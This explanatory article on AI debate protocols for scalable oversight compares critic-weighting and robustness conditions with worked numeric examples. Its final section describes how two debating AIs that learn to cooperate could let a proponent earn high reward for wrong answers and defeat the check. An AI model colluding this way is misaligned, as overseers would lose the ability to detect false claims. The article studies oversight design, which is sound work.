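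Suppose a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. The proponent says 66 do. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 papers do, so the proponent has lied about at least 17 of the 66. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random has at least a 25.8% chance of finding a lie. If the proponent had said only 50 papers support the assumption, a single lie could be enough, and the critic might have only a 2% chance of finding it. The critic could therefore reject the argument as too delicate.

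In general, the critic gives each statement a weight $t_i\ge 0$ so that every set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights, $\rho$ (not the $\rho$ in the stability condition), measures how delicate the argument is. The critic picks statement $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$, so if the conclusion is false, it has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false answer. Here it can give each of the 66 papers a weight of $1/17$, so $\rho=66/17$, or about 3.9.

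If the debate goes through $d$ levels like this, the critic exposes a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With three levels and 99 statements under each claim, the full argument has 970,299 statements at the bottom. A single debate, which ends in one human judgment, exposes a false claim at least 1.7% of the time, and 174 debates together expose it at least 95% of the time.

Doubly-efficient debate would need only one judgment here, but the debaters would have to work through all 970,299 statements. The protocol from Li and colleagues needs more human judgments but much less work by the AIs. They also prove that no protocol can do much better if the judge is an oracle. In this example, any protocol that is right 95% of the time needs at least 53 judgments, including those the critic predicts for itself.

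### Stability and robustness

Chen and colleagues' robustness condition limits how many judgments can be wrong before the conclusion changes. Li and colleagues show that every $\varepsilon$-robust step has a $\rho$ of at most $1/\varepsilon$, because the critic can give every judgment the same weight. They point out that their own condition, which is equivalent to stability, is broader because the critic can use unequal weights.

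Suppose a project goes ahead only if the chief engineer and most of the 999 other staff approve. The engineer and 666 of the staff approve. Reversing the engineer's answer alone changes the result, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 1/1,000, and a robustness protocol would make more than 2,000 checks. In the debate, the critic can give the engineer a weight of 1 and each of the 666 a weight of 1/167. This makes $\rho$ about 5, so the critic finds a lie that matters at least a fifth of the time.

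Neither method is better for every problem. Chen and colleagues' method needs a fixed description of the whole computation, while Li and colleagues' method lets the proponent split its argument as the debate goes on. Neither helps much with a 200-clause contract in which every clause matters equally, because $\rho$ is then 200. The critic then has to know which clause is bad.

### Will the critic do its job?

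Chen and colleagues avoided debate because they doubt that two AIs will be equally capable, that one will be truthful, and that both will have the right incentives.

Doubly-efficient debate answers their doubt about equal abilities well when the proponent can write out its whole argument, because the honest side needs only modest computing power to beat an opponent with unlimited power. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the critic doesn't have to know whether any statement is true, only how the conclusion depends on the statements. But this works well only for arguments with a small $\rho$, and the doubt remains for long and delicate arguments.

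Truthfulness is harder to guarantee. A critic that wants to win has a reason to expose a false step, so none of these protocols needs an AI that values honesty for its own sake. Irving and colleagues base the case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. Li and colleagues prove a version of this claim for arguments that aren't too delicate. But if both AIs make the same wrong prediction about what a lawyer would say, the critic sees nothing to challenge.

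The theorems assume that each debater plays to win. Designers can reward winning during training, but they must also check whether the training worked. The prover–estimator paper suggests measuring the proponent's average reward, which stays below a known threshold if the proponent often answers wrongly and the critic plays well. A high reward is therefore reassuring only if the critic was trying to win. If the two AIs had learned to cooperate, the proponent could earn a high reward for wrong answers.
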